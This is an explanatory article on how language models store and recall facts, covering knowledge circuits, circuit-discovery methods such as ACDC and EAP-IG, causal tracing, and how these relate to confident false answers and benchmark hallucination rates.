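# How Knowledge Circuits Form During Training and Why Language Models State False Facts

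## Facts, transformers and confident errors

A large language model is a neural network that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next word or piece of a word. Developers first train it on a very large body of text, a stage called pretraining, and then adjust its behaviour in shorter training stages. Nobody enters facts into it as records in a database, yet a trained model will complete "The official language of France is" with "French", and will correctly complete prompts about many other facts concerning people, places and works. On some prompts of the same kind, it gives a false answer just as fluently and confidently. Many people call such answers hallucinations.

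Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, which explains how neural networks behave by studying their internal parts, have traced where in a model an answer like "French" comes from. In *Knowledge Circuits in Pretrained Transformers*, Yao, Zhang and colleagues (2024) define a knowledge circuit as the connected parts of a model that matter most for recalling a given fact. Other researchers have followed such parts through training, from the random numbers a network starts with to the finished model. Their results are relevant to diagnosing false answers, which look the same to a user whether the model lacked the fact, had learned something false or failed to use what it had learned.

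### From a prompt to a prediction

Before a model processes a text, a program called the tokenizer cuts it into tokens, which are common words and fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019 and which many studies of factual recall use, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. The example prompt has six tokens: "The", "official", "language", "of", "France" and "is".

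At each position in the text the model gives every token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next. To write a longer answer, the software picks a token from this distribution, appends it and runs the model again. The probability of a whole text of n tokens is therefore a product:

$$P(\text{text}) = p_1 \times p_2 \times \dots \times p_n$$

Here p_k is the probability of the k-th token, t_k, given all the tokens before it.

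In the example, only the prediction after "is" matters. A model that recalls the fact well gives "French" a high probability there and spreads the rest across tokens such as "a", "not" or "English".

GPT-2 is a transformer, the design behind most current language models. It first replaces each token with a vector, a list of numbers. In the largest GPT-2, this vector has 1,600 numbers, as the blogger nostalgebraist (2020) explains in *interpreting GPT*. The vector passes through 48 layers, each of which returns a vector of the same length. A final multiplication turns the result into one number for every token in the vocabulary.

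The running vector is the residual stream, and every token position has its own. Each layer contains several attention heads and one MLP (short for multilayer perceptron, a feed-forward layer). Each of these components reads the stream and adds its output to it. In the notation of Yao and colleagues:

$$R_l = R_{l-1} + \sum_j A_{l,j} + M_l$$

Here R_l is the residual stream after layer l, A_{l,j} is the output of attention head j in that layer, M_l is the output of the MLP, and R_0 is the token's starting vector. Each layer only adds to the stream, so a component can cancel an earlier contribution only by adding its opposite. The final vector is the sum of the starting vector and all the head and MLP outputs, so researchers can ask how much a single head contributed and rerun the model without that contribution.

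Attention heads are the only components that carry information from one position to another. The example depends on them: the model predicts the answer from the vector at the last position, "is", and that vector starts out with nothing in it about France. From the stream at each position a head computes three shorter vectors, a query, a key and a value. The query q at position i and the keys k at all positions up to i determine a set of weights:

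$$a_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d})}{\sum_{m \le i} \exp(q_i \cdot k_m / \sqrt{d})}$$

The subscript j marks the position from which the head reads, and d is the length of the key vectors. This function, the softmax, turns any list of scores into positive weights that sum to one. The weights form the head's attention pattern. Suppose that at "is" the scores inside the exponentials are 4 for "France", 2 for "language" and 0 for each of the four other tokens. The weights are then about 0.83 for "France", 0.11 for "language" and 0.015 for each of the rest. The head mixes the values v in these proportions, multiplies the mixture by an output matrix W_O and adds the result to the stream at "is":

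$$A_i = W_O \sum_{j \le i} a_{ij} v_j$$

A head's queries and keys determine which tokens it attends to, and its values and output matrix determine what it copies from them. Two heads may both place 0.83 of their attention on "France", while one adds a vector that favours "French" and the other adds one that favours "Paris". Attention to the right word is therefore weak evidence that a head supplies the right fact. In trained models, some heads specialise in moving information from the subject (mover heads) and others in responding to the words for the relation, here "official language" (relation heads).

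An MLP works on one position at a time. It multiplies the vector there by a matrix, applies a simple non-linear function to each resulting number, and multiplies the result by a second matrix. At the position of "France", it can add information that the token alone does not carry, such as the fact that the country is in Europe. According to Yao and colleagues, earlier work mainly found that models store knowledge primarily in the MLPs. They consider that view too simple and study how heads and MLPs work together.

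After the last layer, the model multiplies the stream at "is" by the unembedding matrix, which gives one score, or logit, for each token in the vocabulary. A softmax converts these logits into probabilities, whose ratios depend only on the differences between logits. If "French" has a logit of 12 and "English" a logit of 10, "French" is e², or about 7.4, times as likely, whatever the other logits are.

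### What training rewards

Pretraining starts from random weights, which are the numbers in all of these matrices. The training software runs the model on real text and, for each token, computes the cross-entropy loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token.

$$L = -\ln P(t_{i+1} \mid t_1, \dots, t_i)$$

If the text continues with "French" and the model had given it a probability of 0.9, the loss is 0.11. At a probability of 0.01, the loss is 4.61. An optimisation procedure changes all the weights slightly to lower the average loss, then moves on to the next batch of text.

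The loss measures agreement with the text, whether or not the text is true. Training on a sentence that gives Italian as the official language of France makes the model more likely to predict "Italian", just as training on a correct sentence makes it more likely to predict "French". Training text also seldom contains an admission of ignorance where a fact would go. After "The official language of [country] is", the next word is usually the name of a language. A model that has learned this pattern but nothing about the country can still lower its loss by favouring common languages.

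Developers save copies of the weights during training, called checkpoints. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 calls them "snapshots". Researchers can run the same prompt through successive checkpoints to see when "French" first becomes the leading answer and which components changed in the meantime. The average loss is a poor guide to this because it covers every token in the text, and only a small share of those tokens complete a fact.

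### The logit lens

Researchers also want to know how a prediction takes shape within a single run. A common tool for this is the logit lens, which nostalgebraist introduced. A model normally applies the unembedding matrix W_U only after its last layer. The lens applies it to the stream after an earlier layer and reads the result as if the model had stopped there:

$$p_l = \mathrm{softmax}(W_U \, \mathrm{LN}(R_l))$$

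LN stands for layer normalisation, a step that rescales the vector. For the largest GPT-2, the example prompt yields 48 predictions after "is", one for each layer. GPT-2's early predictions are often nonsense or shallow guesses, such as words of the right part of speech. Later ones approach the final output, often well before the last layer. Yao and colleagues apply the same operation to the output of a single head or MLP to see which words that component promotes.

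A network could rotate its vectors at every layer and still compute the same output, and the logit lens would then return gibberish. According to nostalgebraist, the lens works because each layer adds a modest change to a shared vector, which tends to keep the vector in one format from layer to layer. Other models fit this account less well. In *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, Belrose and colleagues (2023) found that the logit lens gave no plausible predictions for models such as BLOOM and GPT-Neo. They warn that even where the lens appears to work, the way a model represents a feature can drift between layers. Their tuned lens trains a separate translation for each layer.

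Both lenses show only correlation. If "French" tops the list at layer 30, the stream there contains something that the unembedding matrix translates into "French". To find out whether later layers use it, researchers have to alter or remove the vector and see whether the answer changes. A word's absence from the list also proves little. In one test in *interpreting GPT*, a passage used "when people say plasma" twice. GPT-2 correctly predicted the second "plasma", but under the lens the word ranked low until the last layers. The information was available to the model all along, at another position or in a form that the lens does not translate.

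### Four conditions behind one false answer

Researchers who study recall represent a fact as a triple of subject, relation and attribute, which in the example is (France, official language, French). The prompt gives the subject and the relation, and the model must produce the attribute.

A confident error is a false answer to which the model gives high probability. A model that gives "Italian" a probability of 0.8 after the example prompt makes a confident error. Another model might spread its probability over twenty languages, and the software might still pick "Italian" at a probability of only 0.06. The user reads the same flat statement in both cases, so the tone of an answer doesn't show how much probability the model gave it. The probability of a single token can also mislead, because a model may split its probability between several wordings of the same answer.

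Suppose a model completes the prompt with "Italian" at a probability of 0.8. At least four conditions inside the model could produce this output.

The model may never have learned the fact, because its training text mentioned it too rarely or not at all. In that case, the model guesses "Italian" from general patterns, because the sentence calls for a language and Italian is a common one in sentences about European countries. Rewording the question will then produce "French" no more often than such guessing would.

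Alternatively, the model may have learned a falsehood from its training text. If the text repeatedly named Italian as the official language of France, every step of recall can work properly and still produce "Italian". That answer has a low training loss because it matches the text. The model should give the same false answer across many different wordings of the question.

The model may also fail to retrieve a fact it has stored. It might complete "France's official language is" with "French" but fail on the original wording because the information stays at the position of "France" and never reaches "is". Researchers can test for this by rewording the prompt, or by copying an internal vector from a successful run into the failed one.

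In the remaining case, the model retrieves the fact but scores another answer higher. For example, some components raise the logit of "French" to 10, while others, which respond to a more frequent association, raise the logit of "Italian" to 11.5. "Italian" is then about 4.5 times as likely as "French", even though the right answer had reached the last position. If researchers remove the components that favour "Italian", "French" should become the more likely answer.

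The boundaries between these conditions are not sharp. A model that saw a fact only a few times in training may store it weakly, so that it recalls the fact under one wording but produces a common association instead under another. The distinction still matters when choosing a remedy, because more or cleaner training text could supply a missing fact or displace a false one, but would less obviously help a model that already stores the right fact and fails to use it.

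### How often leading models answer wrongly

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, runs a benchmark of factual questions that a model may decline to answer. The model has no web search, so it must rely on the knowledge in its weights. Jackson, Keating and colleagues designed the benchmark in response to tests that reward guessing (*AA-Omniscience*, 2025). On a test that counts only correct answers, a guess with any chance of being right raises the expected score. The net score on this benchmark subtracts wrong answers from right ones and counts an abstention as zero. If an answer has probability p of being right, giving it changes the expected score by p − (1 − p), or 2p − 1, so guessing raises the score on average only when p is above one half.

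On Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, which the company launched in October 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 at its highest effort setting has the best net score, 67, and answers 79% of the questions correctly. The net score is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so these figures imply that the model answers about 12% of all questions wrongly. The benchmark's hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among all responses that were not correct, which include partial answers and abstentions. The same figures imply a rate of a little over half for this model.

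Models differ widely on this measure. Google's Gemini 4 Argon has a hallucination rate of 4% on the same version. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, has a rate of 8%, which suggests that a low rate depends more on readiness to abstain than on knowledge. The rate can also change a lot while accuracy changes little. Artificial Analysis reports in *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra has a rate of 51%, down from 92% for its predecessor GPT-5.6 Sol, while accuracy rose only four points. Anthropic reports a change in the other direction for Claude Mythos 5.1, which abstains less often than Mythos 5 and gives both more correct and more incorrect answers.

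All of these figures come only from grading the models' answers. The grader does not see the probability a model gave its answer, so some of the wrong answers may be low-probability guesses rather than confident errors in the strict sense. The grades also do not show whether the model lacked the fact, had learned a false one, failed to retrieve the right one, or retrieved it but gave another answer.

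Watching circuits form during training might explain some of these errors. For a fact that a model never learned, a series of checkpoints could show that no connection from France to French ever appeared. Where two answers compete, the checkpoints could show which association formed first and whether the other ever became as strong. A learned falsehood is harder to explain this way because its circuit may look just like the circuit for a true fact, so the explanation has to come from the training text. Scale is another difficulty, because most of the evidence from checkpoints concerns models with 7 billion parameters (adjustable weights) or fewer, and the developers of Claude, GPT-6 and Gemini do not publish their models' checkpoints.

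## How a knowledge circuit is found and checked

To watch a circuit form, researchers need a way to find it at each checkpoint and a test of whether they found the right parts. In most studies, they represent the model as a graph, choose prompts and a measure of success, and disable connections to see which ones the answer depends on. They then test the circuit by running those connections without the rest of the model.

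### The model as a graph

The nodes of the graph are the input, the attention heads, the MLPs and the output. Because the residual stream is a sum, each component's input splits into one term for each earlier node, and each term is an edge. Researchers can delete the edge from one head to one MLP while every other component still receives that head's output. Heads in the same layer run in parallel, so there are no edges between them.

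In *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024) count 32,491 edges in GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers of 12 attention heads. The total is high because each head's query, key and value inputs count as separate destinations. These inputs receive 31,320 of the edges. Counted the same way, GPT-2 Medium, with 24 layers of 16 heads, has about 232,000 edges.

### Removing what the answer does not need

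Yao and colleagues took facts from a published dataset that groups them by relation, such as the language of a country or the country of a landmark. They selected facts that GPT-2 Medium already recalled, wrote each as an unfinished sentence, and built a circuit for each relation.

The circuits come from ACDC (Automated Circuit Discovery), a program that Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues introduced in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023). ACDC starts at the output and works back towards the input, disabling one edge at a time. If the result hardly changes, ACDC leaves the edge out for the rest of the search. Otherwise it puts the edge back.

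Researchers call the disabling step ablation, and they have to decide what to put in place of the missing value. Zero ablation puts in a vector of zeros. Mean ablation puts in the component's average output over many prompts. Activation patching takes the value from a run on another prompt, for example "The official language of Italy is". Yao and colleagues used zero ablation and gave each edge e the score

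$$S(e) = \log p(\text{answer} \mid \text{full model}) - \log p(\text{answer} \mid \text{edge } e \text{ removed})$$

Suppose the full model gives "French" a probability of 0.60. If removing one edge cuts this to 0.15, that edge's score is ln(0.60/0.15), or 1.39. If removing another cuts it only to 0.59, the score is 0.017. With a threshold of 0.02, the first edge stays and the second is removed. Yao and colleagues also tried thresholds of 0.01 and 0.005, either of which would have kept the second edge. They warn that a high threshold can leave the circuit incomplete and that a low one lets in unnecessary parts. Losses below the threshold can also add up, since removed edges stay out. A hundred removals that each lower the log probability by 0.01 would together take "French" from 0.60 to 0.22.

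A circuit built with this scoring rule tends to include the components that support the right answer but not those that compete with it, which matters for studying false answers. Suppose the right answer is "French" and a head pushes the model towards "Italian". Removing that head's edge makes "French" more likely, so the edge's score is negative. This is below the threshold, so the method drops the edge. Hanna and colleagues instead select edges by the absolute size of their effect, to keep components that work against the right answer.

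### Running the circuit alone

A circuit is faithful if it reproduces the full model's behaviour when everything outside it is disabled. Yao and colleagues call this property completeness, a word that Hanna and colleagues reserve for a circuit that leaves out no important component. To measure it, Yao and colleagues used Hit@10, the share of test facts whose answer ranks among the ten most probable next tokens:

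$$\text{Hit@10} = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}[\text{rank}_i \le 10]$$

N is the number of test facts. The printed formula has the vocabulary size in place of N, which must be a mistake, because it would push every score close to zero.

They tested 14 relations in GPT-2 Medium. The circuits have between 92 and 573 edges, which Yao and colleagues describe as less than 10% of the graph. By the count given above, the share is well under 1%. On the facts used to build the circuits, the full model averages 0.98 and the circuits alone average 0.73. On held-out facts of the same relations, the averages are 0.44 for the model and 0.47 for the circuits. Six of the relations show how much the results vary:

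| Relation | Edges in circuit | Circuit, facts used to build it | Full model, held-out facts | Circuit, held-out facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital city | 451 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Language of a country | 329 | 1.00 | 0.16 | 0.75 |
| Country of a landmark | 278 | 0.60 | 0.16 | 0.36 |
| Native language of a person | 92 | 0.76 | 0.50 | 0.76 |
| Colour inside a fruit | 433 | 0.20 | 0.93 | 0.13 |
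| Gender of an occupation | 226 | 0.66 | 1.00 | 0.66 |
| Average of all 14 relations | | 0.73 | 0.44 | 0.47 |

The averages, 0.44 and 0.47, are close largely because gains on some relations offset losses on others. The circuits do better than the full model on five relations, worse on four and the same on five. For the colour inside a fruit, the circuit loses most of the full model's performance, even on the facts used to build it.

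In the row for capital cities, the circuit recalls every capital used to build it, but both the circuit and the full model score zero on held-out countries. Yao and colleagues chose the building facts because the model got them right. If they did not filter the held-out facts in the same way, the model may not have learned them, or the wording of the prompt may keep city names out of the top ten. Either way, the circuit had no successful recall to reproduce, so this row is not evidence that it works for capitals in general.

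It is also strange that part of a model should recall facts better than the whole model. Yao and colleagues suggest that noise from other components hindered the full model. Their scoring rule would produce the same pattern, since it removes edges that lower the probability of the right answer. Hit@10 may also contribute, because it counts a right answer anywhere in the top ten. A circuit that promoted the same ten common languages after every country would score a hit for every country whose language was among them, without recalling anything about the country. Some of the jump from 0.16 to 0.75 could come from such a change, which Hit@10 cannot distinguish from recall. For relations with only a few possible answers, such as the gender of an occupation, a top-ten rank is even weaker evidence of recall.

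Another weakness of Hit@10 is that a model scores a hit if it ranks "Italian" first and the correct answer, "French", ninth, even though a user would read the false answer. "Facts the model knows" in this experiment can therefore include facts that it gets wrong.

As a control, Yao and colleagues also built random circuits of the same size, which scored zero on all 14 relations. This shows that the choice of edges matters, but random circuits are easy to beat, because one that leaves out almost the whole model probably cannot produce sensible text, let alone the right fact.

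### Cheaper methods for many checkpoints

Yao and colleagues needed one to two days on an NVIDIA A800 processor to compute the circuit for one type of knowledge in GPT-2 Medium. At that rate, computing circuits for ten types of knowledge at twenty checkpoints would take 200 to 400 days. Larger models take even longer because they have more edges to test and each test is slower.

Edge attribution patching (EAP) estimates the effect of every edge at once. It uses a clean prompt and a corrupted prompt that has the same form but a different answer. In one task from Hanna and colleagues, the clean prompt is "Tirana, the capital of" and the corrupted prompt replaces "Tirana" with "Brasilia". The measure of success is the logit of "Albania" minus the logit of "Brazil", and the loss L is its negative. EAP runs the model once on each prompt, then computes the gradient on the clean run, which is the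 rate at which the loss changes when an internal value changes slightly. The estimated effect of an edge is the difference between its clean and corrupted values, multiplied by this gradient.

That estimate fails where the loss is flat. A component may matter a great deal, yet a slight change to its output may make no difference, just as turning down a very bright lamp a little leaves a room light enough to read in. Hanna and colleagues therefore combined EAP with integrated gradients, an older technique that averages the gradient over several points between the two prompts. In their method, EAP-IG, an edge from component u to component v has the score

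$$S(e) = (z'_u - z_u) \cdot \frac{g_1 + g_2 + \dots + g_m}{m}$$

Here z_u and z'_u are the outputs of u on the clean and the corrupted prompt, and g_k is the gradient of the loss with respect to the input of v when the model runs on the k-th of m blended prompts. If t and t' are the token vectors of the clean and the corrupted prompt, the k-th blend is

$$b_k = \frac{k}{m}\, t + \left(1 - \frac{k}{m}\right) t'$$

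Hanna and colleagues found that setting m to 5 was sufficient. The first blended prompt is then one fifth of the way from the corrupted prompt to the clean one, and the fifth is the clean prompt.

For example, suppose an edge carries a single number x, which is 2 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one, and changes linearly as the two inputs are blended. Let the loss be 1 − x when x is below 1, and zero otherwise. Corrupting the edge raises the loss from 0 to 1, so the true effect is 1. The gradient at x = 2 is zero, so EAP gives the edge a score of zero. EAP-IG averages the gradients at x = 0.4, 0.8, 1.2, 1.6 and 2.0, which are −1, −1, 0, 0 and 0. Multiplying the average, −0.4, by the change in x, 0 − 2, gives a score of 0.8.

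On GPT-2 small, Hanna and colleagues compared circuits found by EAP and EAP-IG with circuits found by actual patching. They rescaled the results so that 1 is the full model's performance on clean prompts and 0 is its performance on corrupted ones. On the capitals-and-countries task, which is the closest to factual recall, EAP-IG circuits were more faithful than EAP circuits by at least 0.2 at every size. On subject–verb agreement, EAP circuits were completely unfaithful until they had 1,000 edges. But on a task that asks for a person's name, EAP-IG circuits levelled off at a faithfulness of about 0.6 when the score used logit differences, while circuits from actual patching soon passed 0.8.

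EAP-IG needs little enough compute that Ou, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *How Do LLMs Acquire New Knowledge?*, could use it to find circuits at many checkpoints while small models learned facts about invented people. They kept just enough of the top-scoring edges for the circuit to reach over 70% of the model's performance. That took 8,000 edges in GPT-2 Small, about a quarter of the total, and 20,000 in GPT-2 Medium. Hanna and colleagues had aimed for circuits with 1 to 2% of the edges and at least 85% of the performance. A "knowledge circuit" in a study of training may therefore be a large part of the model. The one in GPT-2 Medium has at least 30 times as many edges as any circuit Yao and colleagues found in that model with ACDC.

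*Information Flow Routes* (Ferrando and Voita, 2024) introduced a method of the same name that needs no corrupted prompt. The method computes how much each head contributes to the residual stream at each position (*The Same But Different*, 2024), then joins the important contributions into a graph. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes one of several ways to measure the contributions of the vectors that an attention head combines, in which vectors closer to the result count for more.

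This makes the method convenient for large collections of ordinary text, where a matching corrupted prompt may not exist. However, according to *The Same But Different*, it tends to find larger circuits and more generic components. A head's prominence in such a route, like a logit lens reading, is only correlational evidence until a researcher ablates the head, because later layers may cancel what it added or leave it unused.

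### The choice of ablation and measure

Faithfulness scores depend heavily on how researchers run the test. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, re-tested a well-known circuit that Wang and colleagues found in GPT-2 small. The model has to complete sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for" with "Mary". Faithfulness here is the difference between the circuit's logits for the right and wrong names, as a percentage of the full model's difference.

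Wang and colleagues had reported a score of 87%. When Miller and colleagues varied the test in ways that looked reasonable, some versions scored above 100% and others below zero, which would mean that the circuit gave the wrong name a higher probability than the right one. Removing edges instead of whole components raised the score. Patching in activations from other prompts instead of average activations lowered it, and so did ablating at every token position instead of only where the circuit was not supposed to act.

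The score also depended on whether the averaging came before or after the division. Suppose the logit gap is 4 on one prompt and 0.5 on another, and the circuit alone produces gaps of 3 and 1. Dividing the average gaps gives 89%, while averaging the percentages for each prompt, 75% and 200%, gives about 138%. Miller and colleagues found the same tendency in the real data. They also found that the score varied widely between prompts, so the circuit matched the model on average but not on many individual sentences. An average score for "language of a country" could likewise hide countries for which the circuit does not work at all.

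Part of the disagreement arises because what a circuit must do depends on the ablation method. Miller and colleagues demonstrated this with tiny transformers whose algorithm they knew exactly, because a program had compiled it into the weights. In one of them, an edge carried only the positions of the tokens. Zero ablation destroyed this information, so the circuit had to include the edge. Patching from another prompt preserved the information, because positions are the same in every prompt, so the circuit did not need the edge.

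To complete "The official language of France is", the model has to work out that a language should follow and that it should be French. Zero ablation can disrupt both steps, so a circuit found with it should include components for both. Patching in activations from "The official language of Italy is" leaves the first step intact and isolates the components that depend on the country. Yao and colleagues used zero ablation, while Ou and colleagues used EAP-IG with corrupted prompts, so their circuits for a similar relation would probably differ even in the same model. Hanna and colleagues add that zeroing an unimportant component can break a model, because zero may lie outside the range of values the component normally produces.

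The choice of measure also affects which components are found. According to the survey *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026), work with ACDC commonly uses the difference between two logits or the KL divergence, which compares the whole distribution of next tokens before and after the change. Yao and colleagues use the log probability of the answer. This falls whenever any other word becomes more likely, so it also registers components that only make "the" or "a" less likely. The logit of "French" minus the logit of "Italian" would register only components that affect the two logits differently, so it is better suited to studying a particular wrong answer.

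Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) report in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* that several interpretability methods, including some causal analyses, can yield plausible explanations of networks with random weights. They argue that researchers should test each explanation against explicit alternatives and state its uncertainty. Studies of training can use the first checkpoint as a control, because its weights are random. If a method finds a convincing "circuit for French" there, its findings at later checkpoints deserve little trust.

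### Components that stand in for each other

An edge can matter and still score close to zero, because other components compensate when it is removed. Researchers call this self-repair, or the hydra effect. For example, *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (Xu, 2026) lists "backup name-movers" among the head types in the circuit that Wang and colleagues found. These heads contribute little while the main heads are working, but take over when a researcher ablates the main heads.

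Suppose two heads can each carry the information that leads to "French", and removing either one alone leaves the probability at 0.59. A method that tests each edge against the intact model gives both a score of 0.017 and discards both. ACDC avoids this by testing the second head with the first still removed. Removing the second head then lowers the probability sharply, so ACDC keeps it. Which of the two heads ends up in the circuit depends on the search order. If that order or a small score changed between two checkpoints, a researcher might conclude that one head had replaced the other when both had been there throughout.

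Removing a whole group of heads at once avoids part of this problem. Xu did this in a model with 51 million parameters, trained on children's stories and on a task that required repeating a code word from earlier in the text. Ablating four heads together cut accuracy on the task from about 0.96 to about 0.20, while ablating four randomly chosen heads in the same layer had no effect. This control is stricter than the random circuits of Yao and colleagues, since the rest of the model stays intact and the two groups differ only in which heads they contain. The result shows that the four heads are necessary for the task, but not that they are sufficient on their own.

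### Shared heads and shared function

Researchers often compare two circuits by their overlap, which is the number of components in both circuits divided by the number in at least one. This measure is appealing for training studies because researchers can calculate the overlap between two checkpoints without running either circuit again.

Hanna and colleagues tested how well overlap predicts function by running the circuit for one task on another. Across all pairs of tasks, node overlap and faithfulness were strongly correlated, at 0.86. Much of that correlation comes from pairs of circuits that share almost nothing or almost everything. For pairs in between, overlap predicted faithfulness poorly. The circuit for naming a capital's country and the circuit for naming the category of a thing (for example, that diamonds are gems) had an overlap of 0.58. The category circuit reached a faithfulness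 of 0.61 on the capitals task, but the capitals circuit reached only 0.2 on the category task. Hanna and colleagues note that the category circuit is much larger, which may be why it also works on other tasks. Which parts two circuits share also matters, because some edges, such as the one from the input to the first MLP, are crucial to many tasks.

Low overlap does not show a difference in function either. Xu trained the 51-million-parameter model six times from different random starting weights. All six learned to repeat the code word, but each used different heads. Heads therefore can't be matched across models by their numbers, and even within one training run a circuit could keep its function while changing its members. Researchers can test whether two checkpoints recall a fact in the same way by running only the edges found at one checkpoint in the other and checking whether "French"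 still comes out.

### How complete an account can be

The parts of a faithful circuit are enough to reproduce an answer under a particular test. Identifying them does not explain what each part computes, and components outside the circuit may still affect the answer in the full model. Progress toward full explanations has been slow even for tiny networks. *AlgZoo* (Hilton, 2026) reports that the largest model that researchers at and around the Alignment Research Center believe they more or less fully understand has 32 parameters. They put substantial effort into understanding a model with 432 parameters but failed.

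Two leading teams now put less weight on full explanation. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) explains that Google DeepMind's interpretability team turned during 2025 from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems on which it can measure progress. Anthropic's team long aimed to understand the mechanisms of neural networks fully by breaking them into interpretable parts. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that over the past year the team has shifted towards research likely to affect AI safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Lindsey's reasons include a growing need to investigate unwanted behaviour in current models, and concern that more of these models' thinking is missing from their written reasoning.

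Some researchers are more hopeful about detailed explanations. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay from the interpretability company Goodfire, Cammarata argues that researchers misread the early evidence that networks pack unrelated concepts into the same neurons. Cammarata found almost no interpretable neurons in the last layer of an early image model, but after ordinary improvements to the architecture, 99 to 100% of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret. Cammarata extends the claim to most neurons in language models with up to trillions of parameters, and presents the essay as a working hypothesis. If the hypothesis is right, researchers could study a model's own neurons directly and build finer circuits than graphs of whole heads and MLPs allow. They would still have to ablate those neurons to learn which ones a model uses to get from "France" to "French".

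## How a trained model recalls a fact

Most explanations of factual recall go back to experiments from 2022 and 2023 on GPT-2 XL, the largest GPT-2, and GPT-J, which has 6 billion parameters. In the resulting account, attention heads in the early layers combine the tokens of the subject's name. MLPs in the early and middle layers then add what the model has stored about that subject, a step called subject enrichment. Information about the relation reaches the final position, and heads in later layers bring the matching attribute there from the subject, a step called extraction.

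"France" is a single token, so the model has little to combine in the example prompt, but this step is essential for other subjects. GPT-2 receives the name of the sprinter Pietro Mennea as "Piet", "ro", "Men" and "nea", and no single fragment identifies him.

### MLPs as key-value memories

The idea that MLPs hold facts comes from the form of their arithmetic. If φ is the non-linear function between an MLP's two matrices, the output is a sum over the MLP's neurons:

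$$\mathrm{MLP}(x) = \sum_i \phi(x \cdot k_i)\, v_i$$

Here x is the vector that the MLP reads, k_i is the i-th column of the first matrix and v_i is the i-th row of the second. The MLP adds a large multiple of the value v_i to the residual stream when x closely matches the key k_i, and little or none of it otherwise. These keys and values are unrelated to those of attention heads. *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (2020) conjectured that each key captures a pattern in the input, and that its value represents the tokens likely to follow that pattern.

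An MLP usually has four times as many neurons as the stream has numbers. In GPT-2 XL that makes 6,400 key-value pairs per layer and about 307,000 in the whole model. A key that matches the vector at "France" could have a value that makes "French", "Paris" and "Europe" more likely. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) still uses this decomposition and compares its parts with the output of sparse autoencoders, which are networks that researchers train separately to split activations into interpretable pieces.

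The formula shows that an MLP could work as a memory, but we need experiments to test whether a model's answer about France depends on its MLPs.

### Causal tracing

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, developed causal tracing, a form of activation patching, to find the internal vectors on which a factual answer depends. It takes three runs of the model. On the clean run, the model completes a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown" with "Seattle", and the researchers record every internal vector. On the corrupted run, they add random noise to the starting vectors of the subject's tokens, which usually spoils the answer. They then repeat the corrupted run but put back one clean vector, at token i and layer l. The indirect effect of that vector is the probability it recovers for the right answer o:

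$$\mathrm{IE} = P_{\text{restored}}(o) - P_{\text{corrupted}}(o)$$

In an example from *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023), the noise cut the probability of "Seattle" from 0.923 to 0.001. If restoring one vector raised that probability to 0.4, the indirect effect would be 0.399.

Across 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring the vector at the last token of the subject in layer 15 (of 48) recovered 8.7 points, nearly half of the loss. Restoring vectors at the final position in the last layers also had strong effects, as expected, because the model reads its prediction from there. Meng and colleagues then restored the outputs of MLPs and attention separately. At the last subject token, MLP outputs recovered up to 6.6 points and attention outputs only 1.6. At the end of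 the prompt, attention outputs had the larger effect.

They also restored early vectors while holding the MLP outputs at the subject's last token at their corrupted values. Restoring a vector from the lowest layers then no longer helped, while restoring one from higher layers kept most of its effect. The early vectors may identify the subject, which the middle MLPs then turn into information the model can use to answer. Meng and colleagues proposed that these MLPs store the facts and that attention in the upper layers copies the result to the final position.

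### What the subject's vector contains

Causal tracing measures how much a vector matters but does not reveal its content. In *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) examined the content with the logit lens. They tested GPT-2 XL and GPT-J on about 1,200 facts each, all of which the models had recalled correctly. At the subject's last token, they measured what share of the 50 highest-ranked words appeared in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject, excluding common words. They call this share the attributes rate.

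For "Iron Man", the top words at layer 40 of GPT-2 XL included "Marvel", "armor" and "Stark". The attributes rate rose through the layers to nearly 50%. The average of the subject's starting vectors gave a rate of only 4.1% in GPT-2 XL, so the layers must add most of this information. To find out which components supply it, Geva and colleagues zeroed the outputs of ten consecutive layers at the subject's last token. Zeroing early MLP outputs cut the attributes rate at layer 40 by about 88%, while zeroing attention outputs cut it by less than 30%.

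An enriched vector seems to hold many associations with the subject, some more accurate than others. For Sukarno, the first president of Indonesia, the top words included "Indonesia" and "Jakarta" but also "Thailand" and "Bangkok". The attributes rate doesn't separate true attributes from other associations, because it counts any uncommon word from a paragraph about the subject. Later layers still have to select from these associations.

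The position of the relation in the prompt also matters. In "France's official language is", the model processes "France" before it reaches the relation, so the vector at "France" cannot depend on which attribute the prompt requests. In "The official language of France is", attention can move information about the relation into that vector as the model computes it.

### Attention knockout and extraction

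To see when the final position receives this information, Geva and colleagues blocked attention from that position to chosen tokens, a method they call attention knockout. They set the relevant attention scores to minus infinity, which the softmax turns into weights of zero. Information can get around a block in a single layer, so they blocked attention in nine neighbouring layers at a time in GPT-2 XL and five in GPT-J.

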